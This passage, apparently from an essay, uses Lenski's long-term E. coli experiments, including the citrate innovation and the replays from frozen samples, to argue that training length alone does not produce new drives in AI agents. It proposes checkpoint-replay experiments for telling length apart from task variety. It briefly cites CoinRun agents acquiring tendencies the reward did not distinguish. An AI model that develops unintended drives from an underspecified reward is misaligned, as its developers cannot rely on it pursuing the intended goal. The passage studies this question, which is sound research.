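better than a curve that levels off. The numbers a and b are positive constants, so this curve has no upper limit, although each further gain takes longer than the last.

These results count against a simple version of the claim that evolution soon runs out of improvements, but they do not support the claim that time brings new motives. The bacteria had the same sugar and the same temperature every day, and they improved mostly by doing the same thing better. All twelve populations also lost the ability to live on ribose, a sugar their flasks never contained. More time in one environment can make a creature more specialised instead of giving it more things to pursue.

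The liquid in the flasks contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on it and grew much larger. The other eleven populations had the same food and the same amount of time, but none of them has evolved this ability.

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then restarted that population's evolution from the frozen samples. Bacteria from after about generation 20,000 sometimes evolved the ability again, but those from before did not. An earlier mutation seems to have made the ability easier to evolve. Time mattered because it gave that mutation a chance to occur, but flasks that began alike had different results after the same length of time.

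### Why length alone does not decide

The formula for a pass-or-fail episode gives a more general reason. Once an agent nearly always passes, it learns almost nothing from further episodes. A harder or different task lowers the pass rate p and makes the results informative again. Animals kept facing new tasks, so their history was varied as well as long. A training run can be long without being varied, so researchers would have to separate the effects of length and variety before concluding that length produces drives.

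More episodes also can't supply information that the reward leaves out, as the CoinRun agents showed. If two tendencies always earn the same score, chance can affect which one grows. Two runs of the same length could therefore produce different drives, much as the bacteria in only one of the flasks evolved to use citrate.

Researchers could measure this by adapting Lenski's method. They could save copies of an agent at regular points in training, restart several from each point with different random choices, and continue some on the old tasks and others on new ones. If the restarted agents all acquired the same drive, the tasks probably favoured it. If only the copies from late in training acquired it, some earlier change must have made it possible. If drives appeared only on the new tasks, extra computation spent on the old ones would have done little except improve the agents' skill at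 them.
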